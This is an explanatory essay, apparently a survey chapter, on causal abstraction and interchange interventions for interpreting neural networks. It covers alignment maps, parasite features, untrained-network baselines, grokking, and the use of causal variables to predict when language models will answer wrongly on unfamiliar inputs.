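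*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) adds evidence about curved arrangements in particular. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged its activations for each answer and fitted a curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activations with a series of points between the averages for two days, following either the curve or a straight line.

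Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was occasionally more likely than any single day. This is because the straight line passes near the centre of the circle, where it is not close to any day. If the seven days are equally spaced, the line's midpoint is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues found similar results for months, letters and ages. For ages, distances between the model's outputs had a correlation of only 0.36 with straight-line distances between activations, but 0.999 with distances along the curve.

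*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same problem with a language model's belief about a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. Moving the model's activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 made its predictions far too spread out around 500. Moving them along the curve instead shifted the mean and kept the spread about right.

These results are good evidence that the curve matters when researchers create intermediate values, but they are not examples of what Geiger, Harding and Icard were looking for, although Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the weekday study. An interchange intervention copies a value that a real input produced, so the value is already on the curve, and a rotation can still isolate the plane or larger space that contains the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's whole activation at one position, so their experiment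 did not test whether the day could be separated from everything else stored there.

There is therefore good evidence that pretrained language models have features with several dimensions, and that some of these features are curved in ways that affect the output. Variables that only a non-linear map can separate have been found in small networks but not yet in pretrained language models. This is weak evidence that language models lack them, because most researchers have looked only with linear maps. But non-linear maps can achieve a high IIA even in untrained networks, and when Sutter and colleagues used them to repeat the same-or-different experiment, the first layer no longer stood out as the best match.

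### Control on the tested inputs

A successful interchange intervention makes the network answer as if an intermediate result had been different. But interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over inputs, so the intervention may work on only some of them. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to identify those inputs.

They trained a small version of GPT-2 to calculate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are each true half the time. They deliberately started with a crude hypothesis that had only one variable, the final answer. At one place in the network, DAS gave this hypothesis an IIA of 0.78. They then linked any two inputs for which swapping worked in both directions, and looked for groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. They found two groups, one where p and q were both true and one where at least one of them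 was false. Swaps between the two groups often failed.

The explanation is that this part of the network tracks only r. When p or q is false, the answer is the same as r, so a record of r looks just like a record of the answer. When p and q are both true, the answer is always "true", and copying r from another input in the same group changes nothing. The swap goes wrong when the source's r is false and p and q are both true in exactly one of the two inputs. The probability of this is

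1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 ≈ 0.19,

so a swap that copied only r would have an IIA of about 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured.

They used this result to improve the hypothesis by adding "p and q" as a variable of its own, which DAS then found almost perfectly at a later position. But if they had tested only inputs in which p or q was false, the crude hypothesis would have scored almost perfectly, and they would have had no reason to change it. In the Alpaca experiment, Wu and colleagues tested only price ranges between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on others. Their interventions control Alpaca's answers for ranges of that width, with an IIA of 0.90, but may not for a range of 50 cents.

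## Control experiments that find variables a network does not use

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may result more from the alignment map than from the network. Researchers choose the map that makes their interventions succeed, and if they have enough maps to choose from, one may succeed for a variable the network never uses. They can check for this by testing the same method where it should fail, such as on a network with random weights. Philosophers encountered the same problem much earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

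### Rocks and walls

Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, and we watch a rock for four seconds. The rock's atoms never stop moving, so it is in a different microstate each second, which we can label r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. For an automaton that goes through A, A, B, A, we only need to change the definitions. John Searle claimed in 1992 that, on this understanding of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

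Putnam's A and B have two realisers each, but they are as arbitrary as the red-blue grouping of coin tosses. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a rock must also match an automaton's causal structure to implement it. An automaton has a rule for every state it could be in, so the rock must follow those rules from any state, not just along the path it happened to take.

Chalmers realised that this was still too weak for automata that take no input. If we attach a clock and a dial to the rock, the clock moves on every second whatever else happens, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a different sequence of microstates, and we can label each sequence separately to fit the automaton's rules. He therefore also required the object to have separate parts, one for each part of the computation's state, with the right causal relations between them. Geiger, Harding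 and Icard find this reply compelling and propose causal abstraction as a more exact account of what has to match.

Causal abstraction keeps both of Chalmers's requirements, since the two levels must agree under interventions and each high-level variable must have its own corresponding part. But once an alignment map is applied, these parts belong to a new description of the activations and need not be parts of the network itself. Putnam's problem therefore returns if any invertible map is allowed.

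### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved this as a theorem. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, and all interchange interventions give the results that the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs could be written in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
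2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for every possible answer, there is some activation pattern that makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
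5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The second and third assumptions are the least obvious. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second assumption with probability one, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in principle for a language model with a large vocabulary, but in practice such models seem able to produce every word.

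The proof works by letting the map do the algorithm's job. Suppose a network decides whether two numbers are both odd or both even. There are four kinds of input:

| Input | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | Even | Yes |
| 2 | Even | Odd | No |
| 3 | Odd | Even | No |
| 4 | Odd | Odd | Yes |

One layer of the network has a different activation pattern for each of the four inputs. Suppose the map describes these patterns with the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either half of a pair identifies the input, so the left half can stand for any variable that depends only on the input. For example, if the algorithm stores whether the first number in the input is odd, the left half can stand for that.

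If input 2 is the base and input 3 is the source, copying the left half of the pair gives (3, 2). According to the algorithm, the first number now counts as odd and the second is still odd, so the answer should be "yes". No input produces (3, 2), so we can choose an activation pattern for it that makes the rest of the network answer "yes". We can do the same for all 12 mixed pairs.

Another algorithm might store whether the two numbers match. Copying this variable from input 3 should make the answer "no", so we let (3, 2) describe a pattern that makes the network answer "no". Eight of the 12 mixed pairs need a new pattern. With the same weights, the network now also passes every test for the second algorithm. The map is a table of the answers that the algorithm would give, and the network only outputs them.

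The general proof has to handle infinitely many inputs and several layers, but the idea is the same. A layer's activation space has uncountably many points, and the inputs produce only countably many of them, so there are always enough unused patterns.

Constructing the map in the proof requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every input, so such a map may be impossible to find even though it exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. They also tested experimentally whether flexible maps can be learned from a limited number of examples.

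### Untrained networks

For these experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the alignment map. They could make it more flexible by adding layers or neurons, and they trained it the same way as the rotations in distributed alignment search (DAS).

They first returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. The algorithm stored both relations. With the most flexible maps, its IIA was over 80% in a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. Since the network had not learned anything, the maps must account for most of this score.

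The second task used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can examine at many stages of training. The input is a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the algorithm outputs the other person's name.

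Models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned this task, while those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless found maps that aligned the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. The two small models aligned less well after training than before, possibly because their activations had come to point in similar directions, which makes it harder for a map to tell inputs apart.

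These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The proof needs this assumption only for runs without swaps, where the map and its inverse cancel out and the output is the network's own answer. When a swap mixes two inputs, the map can produce the correct answer even if the network would have been wrong about both. IIA counts only the answers after swaps, so it can be perfect for a model that cannot do the task.

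The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training. A map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, but maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close to one only in the fully trained model. The linear maps' scores also rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned.

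Sutter and colleagues say they are tempted by this argument for linear maps but cannot make it formal. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have been learning part of the task.

In the network that compared pairs, no map worked well for the algorithm that stores only which object came first. It scored around 50% in all layers, although the theorem might lead us to expect a perfect map. Strictly, the theorem does not cover this network, because its inputs are lists of real numbers and so are uncountable. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their maps, since further tests suggested that the hidden layers do encode the first object. So the network seems to retain the objects, even if its later steps depend only on whether they are the same.

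Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between maps that are too restrictive and maps that are too permissive. Researchers have not agreed on how permissive a map should be.

### Swapping along a mixed direction

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that linear maps can also find variables a network does not use. A network with three neurons can show the problem. Its input x is 1 or −1. The first neuron copies x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0. The third copies x and is connected to the output. The output is the third activation plus twice the second, so it always equals x.

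Suppose the base is 1 and the source is −1. We can swap single neurons, or swap along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons.

| What we swap | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First neuron | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway direction | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Third neuron | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

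The network carries x to the output through the third neuron. Swapping along the halfway direction leaves that neuron unchanged, yet it changes the output exactly as if the network stored x in that direction. This happens because the first neuron carries information about x and the second, which is normally inactive, can change the output. Swapping either of these two neurons alone has no effect on the output.

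Makelov and colleagues called such cases interpretability illusions, and considered the interventions unfaithful because they use a direction that the rest of the network ignores. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes these cases as combinations of two directions, one that separates inputs but has no effect and another that has an effect but does not separate inputs.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that this is not a good reason. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) A network may write a variable along one direction and read it along another that is not quite parallel. Suppose two neurons both copy x, and the output depends only on the second. The network then stores x along the direction halfway between them, and the first neuron's part of that direction has no effect on the output. Swapping activations along the halfway direction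 replaces both copies of x, and nobody would call the result an illusion. Wu and colleagues also argued that some illusions may come from how researchers evaluate interventions, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

The reply is right that a direction can have an ignored part and still be the one the network uses. But this does not show that the network uses the direction in the first example, where the second neuron varies only when somebody intervenes. The two examples differ in whether the part of the direction that influences the output carries the variable during normal operation.

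### Gender and verbs

In examples like Makelov's, the inactive neuron is at least a reason for suspicion. Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that the same construction also works with two directions that are both active, and even useful, when the network runs normally. They call the result a parasite feature.

One thought experiment starts with an English language model that continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The model has a direction that influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. A copy of the model has one extra neuron, which is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

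Consider the absurd hypothesis that the model uses singular verbs after men and plural verbs after women. The first coordinate is the extra neuron, and the second is the position along the direction for verbs, where a positive value leads to "are". Suppose "the man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), with the same second coordinate because both are singular. Swapping along the halfway direction, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "the man next to the counter are". Swapping the other way gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. The subject's gender appears to control the verb, although the neuron that records gender is not connected to anything downstream.

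A rotation has limited power to do this, because it reads and writes along the same direction. If the second coordinate were −5 instead of −0.5, the same swap would only raise it to −4. A general linear map can read along one direction r and write along another, w:

new activations = b + (r·s − r·b)w.

Here b and s are still the base and source activations, and r·w must equal 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3), the swap raises the second coordinate from −5 to −5 + 2 × 3 = 1, which makes the verb plural.

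Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists if three conditions hold. Some direction must separate the two classes of input, and some direction must steer the output. The classes must also be far enough apart, relative to the differences within each class, that swapping between classes changes the output but swapping within a class does not. The two directions need not be related. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

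The proof rests on the unstated assumption that the network already gives the algorithm's answer when nothing is swapped. The model with the gender neuron violates this assumption because it correctly writes "is" after "the woman", so ordinary accuracy is enough to reject the absurd hypothesis. Parasite features are a serious problem only when the algorithm gives the right answers, because behaviour cannot then expose them.

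### Agreement and addition in real models

A real language model doesn't need an added gender neuron, because it must already represent gender to choose between "he" and "she". Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for the absurd feature in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates the activations, applies a linear map to two of the coordinates, and swaps one of them. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others.

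The map gave the subject's gender a strong influence on the verb in many layers, more than a rotation alone did. In Qwen2-1.5B, another language model, the best swap with this map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both methods multiplied the odds by about 13, so the standard version of DAS, which uses a rotation, can also find parasite features. The same kind of map applied to a real variable in Pythia-1B, whether the subject is singular or plural, multiplied the odds by about 74.

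Their second task was two-digit addition. When we add 27 and 64, the units make 11, so we carry one to the tens. In a benchmark published in 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues had proposed that a language model might store whether there is a carry. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations could not find such a variable in it.

The slightly more flexible map appeared to find a carry variable. For example, if the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, swapping the source's carry value into the base should lower the answer to 81. After such swaps, the model gives the expected answers with high accuracy. Without further checks, this would have looked like the discovery of a variable that rotations had missed.

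In the first of three checks, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. All the ordinary sums lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. When they repeated the check for subject number, a real variable, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs.

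Next, they removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model can evidently add without the plane, but this does not prove that it does not normally use the plane. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the drop, though tiny, was more than twice the spread for random planes.

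In the third and most telling check, they trained the map to make the carry change the answer by some other number n instead of 10. No sensible way of adding adds 3 because there is a carry, yet the interventions were at least 96.6% accurate for every n from 1 to 9. The method would therefore have succeeded with 10 whether or not the model uses a carry in this way. This removes the evidence for the variable but doesn't prove that it is absent, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that the model may store a carry in some non-linear form.

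The definition of a parasitic feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, but the paper defines independence only informally. It offers two signs of independence. One is that a competent model would have no reason to connect the two properties, and the other is that moving along one direction does not affect how the other influences the output. We know enough grammar to apply the first sign to gender and verbs, but applying it to a task whose solution nobody understands would require already knowing a good deal about that solution.

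One could also accept parasite features as real. The standard that Geiger, Harding and Icard applied to the two-wire circuit requires only control over the output in the algorithm's terms, and Llama may well implement the carry by that standard. But the same standard would also admit a carry that adds 3, at least as a variable for steering the model. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants to control the answer, but it reveals very little about how the model adds.

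### Several algorithms for one network

Even without parasites, the tests may not single out one algorithm. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of the network's activation space. In statistical terms, the algorithm is not identifiable, meaning that more than one candidate would produce the same evidence.

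Some of this is harmless, since one description may be less detailed than another, as with the two successful hypotheses about Alpaca. The two-wire circuit is more troubling because its two descriptions contradict each other about which intermediate results it uses.

One algorithm can align with different parts of a network, perhaps because the network stores the variable more than once, as Horgan suggested a brain might do with a mental state. Or one alignment may be genuine and the others parasitic, since any pair of directions that meets the theorem's conditions produces another alignment. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that finding only one alignment would not show that it is genuine, because it too could be parasitic.

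### How far the safeguards help

The simplest safeguard is to limit the map's complexity. This works against tables of answers; linear maps, for example, score poorly in untrained Pythia models. But a rotation cannot separate the symbols in an onion code, and it can still find parasites, as it did in GPT-2 Medium. It is also unclear where to set the limit. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activations. Some proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, and others proposed reporting accuracy together with complexity, but Sutter and colleagues note that the debate was never resolved.

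An untrained network gives a baseline. If a map scores 100% on a network with random weights, then 100% on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the variable. This check is easy to run, and it disqualifies the eight-layer map that looked perfect at every stage of Pythia's training. It is much less effective against parasites. A trained model may have learned one direction that detects gender, which it uses for pronouns, and another that controls verbs, which it uses for grammar. A map that joins the two could easily score higher than it would on an untrained model, but the difference would only show that training produced the directions, not that the model connects them.

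Testing a map on held-out inputs can reveal that it has memorised its training examples, if the held-out inputs differ enough from those examples. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. They conclude that generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis, which fits the view that a good explanation must predict new cases.

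Parasites can pass this test too. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment leading to "positive" and food to "negative". None of the nouns or adjectives in the test appeared in the training sentences, but swapping the topic still made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other answer. The map generalised because the model distinguishes food from entertainment and has a direction that steers sentiment.

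Researchers can also check whether an intervention produces activations that the network never has on real inputs. This check would detect the neuron that is normally always 0. It is less reliable for parasites, because the direction for plural verbs is active whenever the subject is plural. A swap may give "the man" an activation that often occurs in the model, but never with that sentence.

A better control for parasites is to run the same search for a variable that the network almost certainly does not use, such as the carry that adds 3. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a similar control for probes in 2019, testing whether a probe could learn arbitrary labels as easily as real ones. Aryaman Arora and colleagues adapted it to interventions in 2024. If the implausible variable scores as well as the plausible one, the plausible variable's score is not evidence that the network uses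 it. If the implausible variable scores much worse, the case for the plausible one is stronger, but it still depends on the choice of control. For example, a map that cannot make a carry add 3 might still connect the carry to a direction that adds 10, if that direction is easier to reach.

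## Generalisation from single states to classes of inputs

Control experiments test whether a network uses a variable on the inputs that researchers chose. Most people who study a network also want to know what it will do with other inputs. A macrovariable M can tell them, provided that the output f depends on the input x only through M:

f(x) = g(M(x)) for some function g.

All inputs in a cell then have the same output, so we can test one member and know the output for the rest.

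### Ten thousand inputs, four cells

One example is the task of deciding whether two pairs of symbols show the same relation. Each of the four positions holds one of the ten symbols 0 to 9, so there are 10,000 inputs, but the two pairs have only four combinations of "same" and "different".

| First pair | Second pair | Number of inputs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 900 | No |
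| Different | Same | 900 | No |
| Different | Different | 8,100 | Yes |

The answer for 3, 3, 7, 2 is "no". If only the two relations matter, the answer is also "no" for 5, 5, 1, 9 and for the 898 other inputs in that cell. Jade fails this condition when the effect is the weight of a carving.

A network that uses these cells has to assign a new input to the right cell and use the cell's value correctly. Either step can fail without the other. Suppose a network checks for sameness by consulting a stored list of the ten matching pairs, and someone gives it #, #, 7, 2. The pair #, # is not on the list, so the network classifies it as different. Its later layers use that value correctly, but the network answers "yes" when the right answer is "no". A network that subtracts one activation from the other and checks for zero would get this input right.

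Interchange interventions copy a value that the network has already assigned to a source input, so they mainly test how the network uses that value. A perfect score on the digits is therefore weak evidence of what the network will do with #.

### The cost of finding the grouping

Learning theory has a standard formula for how many examples a learner needs. Suppose the learner considers a finite set H of rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits m random examples. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits all m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that any such rule in H survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules. This is no more than δ if

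m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Let ε and δ both be 0.05, so that the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that is right on at least 95% of inputs. If every yes/no rule for the 10,000 inputs is possible, H has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ members and the formula gives about 139,000 examples. If the answer depends only on which of the four combinations an input has, H has 2⁴ = 16 members and the formula gives about 116.

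These numbers of examples are always enough, but a learner may need fewer. A learner that memorises every input it sees and guesses the rest would need roughly 23,000 random examples to be wrong only about 5% of the time, which is still far more than 116.

The figure of 116 assumes that the learner already knows the grouping. Any yes/no rule depends on some grouping, since we can always put the "yes" inputs in one cell and the "no" inputs in another, so it is no help to know merely that a good grouping exists. The difficulty has moved from learning the rule to finding the cells. Partial knowledge of the cells does help, however:

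| What the learner knows in advance | Rules to consider | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 138,690 |
| Each pair matters only through some yes/no property | At most 2²⁰⁴ | 2,888 |
| The property is the same one for both pairs | At most 2¹⁰⁴ | 1,502 |
| The property is whether the two symbols match | 16 | 116 |

A pair has 100 possible values and so 2¹⁰⁰ possible yes/no properties, which explains the exponents in the middle rows. Most of the reduction comes from treating the two pairs separately, before the learner has any information about sameness.

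The formula also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the examples. Inputs with two matching pairs make up only 1% of the total, so a learner could be wrong about all of them and still meet the 95% standard. It would then do badly in a setting where matching pairs are common.

### Grokking

Neural networks usually have to learn the grouping themselves, and researchers can watch this happen in some small networks. Power and colleagues documented the best-known case in 2022, in networks learning modular arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) recounts that such a network first memorises its training examples perfectly, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

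Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. There are 144 ordered pairs of hours but only 12 answers, each with 12 realisers, such as 9 + 5, 1 + 1 and 6 + 8. A network could store all 144 answers in a table. It could also represent each number as an angle, 30° per hour, and add the angles. Then 9 is 270°, 5 is 150°, and their sum is 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can do this with sines and cosines, since

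cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

According to *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that circuits of this kind, built from sines and cosines, replace the memorised table. The angle of the sum is a macrovariable that has the same value for all 12 realisers of an answer. A network that has learned this macrovariable does not need a separate record of 6 + 8. Accuracy on the training examples is perfect with either the table or the circuits, so it does not show which one the network is using.

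Researchers have since tried to explain the delay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* cites evidence that separate subnetworks compete until a sparse one that generalises wins, and that the weights shrink towards simpler solutions. It also fits a power law for when generalisation begins, using 384 training configurations. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. As the clock gets more hours, fewer network sizes show a consistent delay. With 193, 197 or 199 hours, no network size tested showed a delay in all ten runs. So the delay may not be essential to finding the general rule.

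It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models, because modular arithmetic is unusual in having a single exact rule and a complete list of inputs. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalisation in grammar by testing a model at successive points in its training, and cites an earlier argument that language models learn to copy text in a grokking-like way. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the evidence that generalisation emerges together with algorithmic structure as suggestive, which seems about right.

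### Predicting when a language model will be right

Suppose a language model gets familiar inputs right by computing a certain variable. Whether it also computes that variable on an unfamiliar input should then be a clue to whether its answer is right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, using five tasks:

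- identifying which of two people in a sentence receives an object;
- deciding whether a price is within a range;
- naming the country of a city;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions;
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

They wanted to predict which of a model's answers were wrong without knowing the right ones. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate its variables in the model on prompts that the model answered correctly. They then altered the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs or giving the people in the sentence Chinese names. The model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points, depending on the task and the alteration.

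Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer and the activations that carry the variable.
2. Copy those activations into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether the answers change in the way that the answer to the new prompt implies.

Suppose the model answers that a city is in Peru, and we copy its "country" variable into a prompt about a different city. If the model answers "Peru" there too, the variable is enough to account for the original answer, and the method counts this as evidence for the variable. If the model answers something else, the original answer must have depended on other things in the prompt, and the method counts this as evidence against the variable.

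Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to distinguish the variable's values on familiar prompts. If the classifier identifies the value on a new prompt with low confidence, the method flags the answer to that prompt as possibly wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer. The other was a probe trained to predict correctness from activations chosen without regard to their causal role, such as those at the last word of the prompt. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Counterfactual simulation had the highest score in eight of the ten altered settings, including these six:

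| Task and alteration | Best confidence score | Probe at the last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who receives the object, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, new prompt language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city, unusual examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
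| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Over all the altered settings, it improved on earlier baselines by an average of 13.84%.

The probe for price ranges is a good example of a proxy. It scored 0.955 on prompts with dollar signs, better than the 0.907 of counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.627 with a different currency sign. Confidence also became less reliable as the prompts became stranger. With example cities in Suriname instead of Vietnam, the best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while the score for counterfactual simulation barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.931.

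Huang and colleagues conclude that causal variables are the most robust predictors of correctness. Their results support this for counterfactual simulation, but less clearly for ordinary correctness probes trained on the activations that carry the variables. With the new currency sign, such a probe scored only 0.693. With a reworded story about who receives the object, it scored 0.665, while a probe on activations outside the variable scored 0.749. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from testing what the variable does, not just from knowing which activations carry it.

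Counterfactual simulation can also miss errors when it derives the expected answers from the model's own answer. If the model has stored the wrong country for a city, copying the variable into other prompts will produce the same wrong country each time, and the result will pass the test. The method is good at detecting when the output depends on more than the cell, but it can miss an input that the model consistently assigns to the wrong cell.

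It also needs an algorithm to start from. For the exam questions, which range from algebra to international law, Huang and colleagues could model only how the model selects an option. On unaltered questions, confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785).

When alignments have similar interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Scores for predicting correctness generally rose with IIA, but some variables in early layers had a high IIA and predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

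Certifying a macrovariable requires an independent way to determine which changes should make no difference. In these experiments the task provides one, because whether 5 is between 3 and 7 does not depend on the currency, as long as all three amounts use the same currency. Few of the tasks people give language models are so clearly specified.

Other researchers study whether a model uses the same circuit, the set of connected parts that produces its answer, across different inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, argues from three case studies that this consistency can predict aspects of generalisation. *Inside-Out* derives measures from the circuits of vision transformers to choose among models when the new images are unlabelled and to monitor a model already in use.

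### Variables native to the system

If alignment maps are unrestricted, nearly any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept this for implementation, but they expect more of an explanation. They think control over a system's output would be all we could ask for if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one system at one time. But we usually observe only a small sample of what a system does, we may want to know how it will behave after further training, and tasks such as summarising a text have no complete list of cases. A good explanation must therefore predict behaviour that nobody has observed.

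They argue that such predictions require variables that the system itself uses. When # first appears, the network itself has to assign the pair #, # to "same", and the researcher's map cannot do this for it. A map built to fit the digits may not cover the new activation, or may translate it arbitrarily.

A useful explanation can also be slightly inaccurate. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one, which it wrongly treats as matching. An algorithm that included this mistake would fit the network perfectly. But the simpler algorithm without it may be a better guide to new inputs, and it lets us say that the network misrepresented that pair.

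The word "native" is the weak point, because if native variables are simply those that let us predict new behaviour, then prediction requires them by definition. Geiger and colleagues consider linearity as a partial criterion, but expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They propose looking for an independent criterion in how the system learns. They also cite Huang and colleagues' results, which used only linear maps, as evidence that locating causal variables helps with prediction.

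### A proxy that generalises for a while

Proxies make this position harder to apply, because a proxy can succeed on thousands of new inputs before it fails. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created such cases deliberately. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject sequences of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data:

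- Counting: accept if there are as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: accept if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `))`. Only the counting rule accepts `)(`, in which the first bracket closes nothing. The training data contained only sequences that both rules classify the same way. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of this kind, so all of them generalised by the usual standard.

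On sequences where the rules disagree, the models fell into distinct groups, with some following counting and others following nesting. A few one-layer models used neither rule and accepted any sequence that started with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on that test for familiar sequences, because it wrongly accepts half of the ones they should reject.

Models that learned to count are no great problem for Geiger and colleagues. The count may well be native to such a model, and an explanation based on it correctly predicts that the model will accept `)(`, while one based on nesting does not. The two explanations make the same predictions about the model's output on familiar sequences, but interventions on its internal variables might distinguish them.

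The first-symbol models are harder to accommodate. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic belongs to a vestigial circuit that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress, but only on familiar sequences. In support, they observe that many one-layer counting models passed through a similar phase during training, and that the heuristic survived only in models trained without weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. If they are right, a researcher could find a native variable that fully explains a model's answers on familiar sequences but still mispredict its answers on others, where a different part of the network takes over. Geiger and colleagues could reply that the vestigial circuit is native too and that a full explanation would include it. That is fair, but interventions on familiar sequences might not reveal the circuit.

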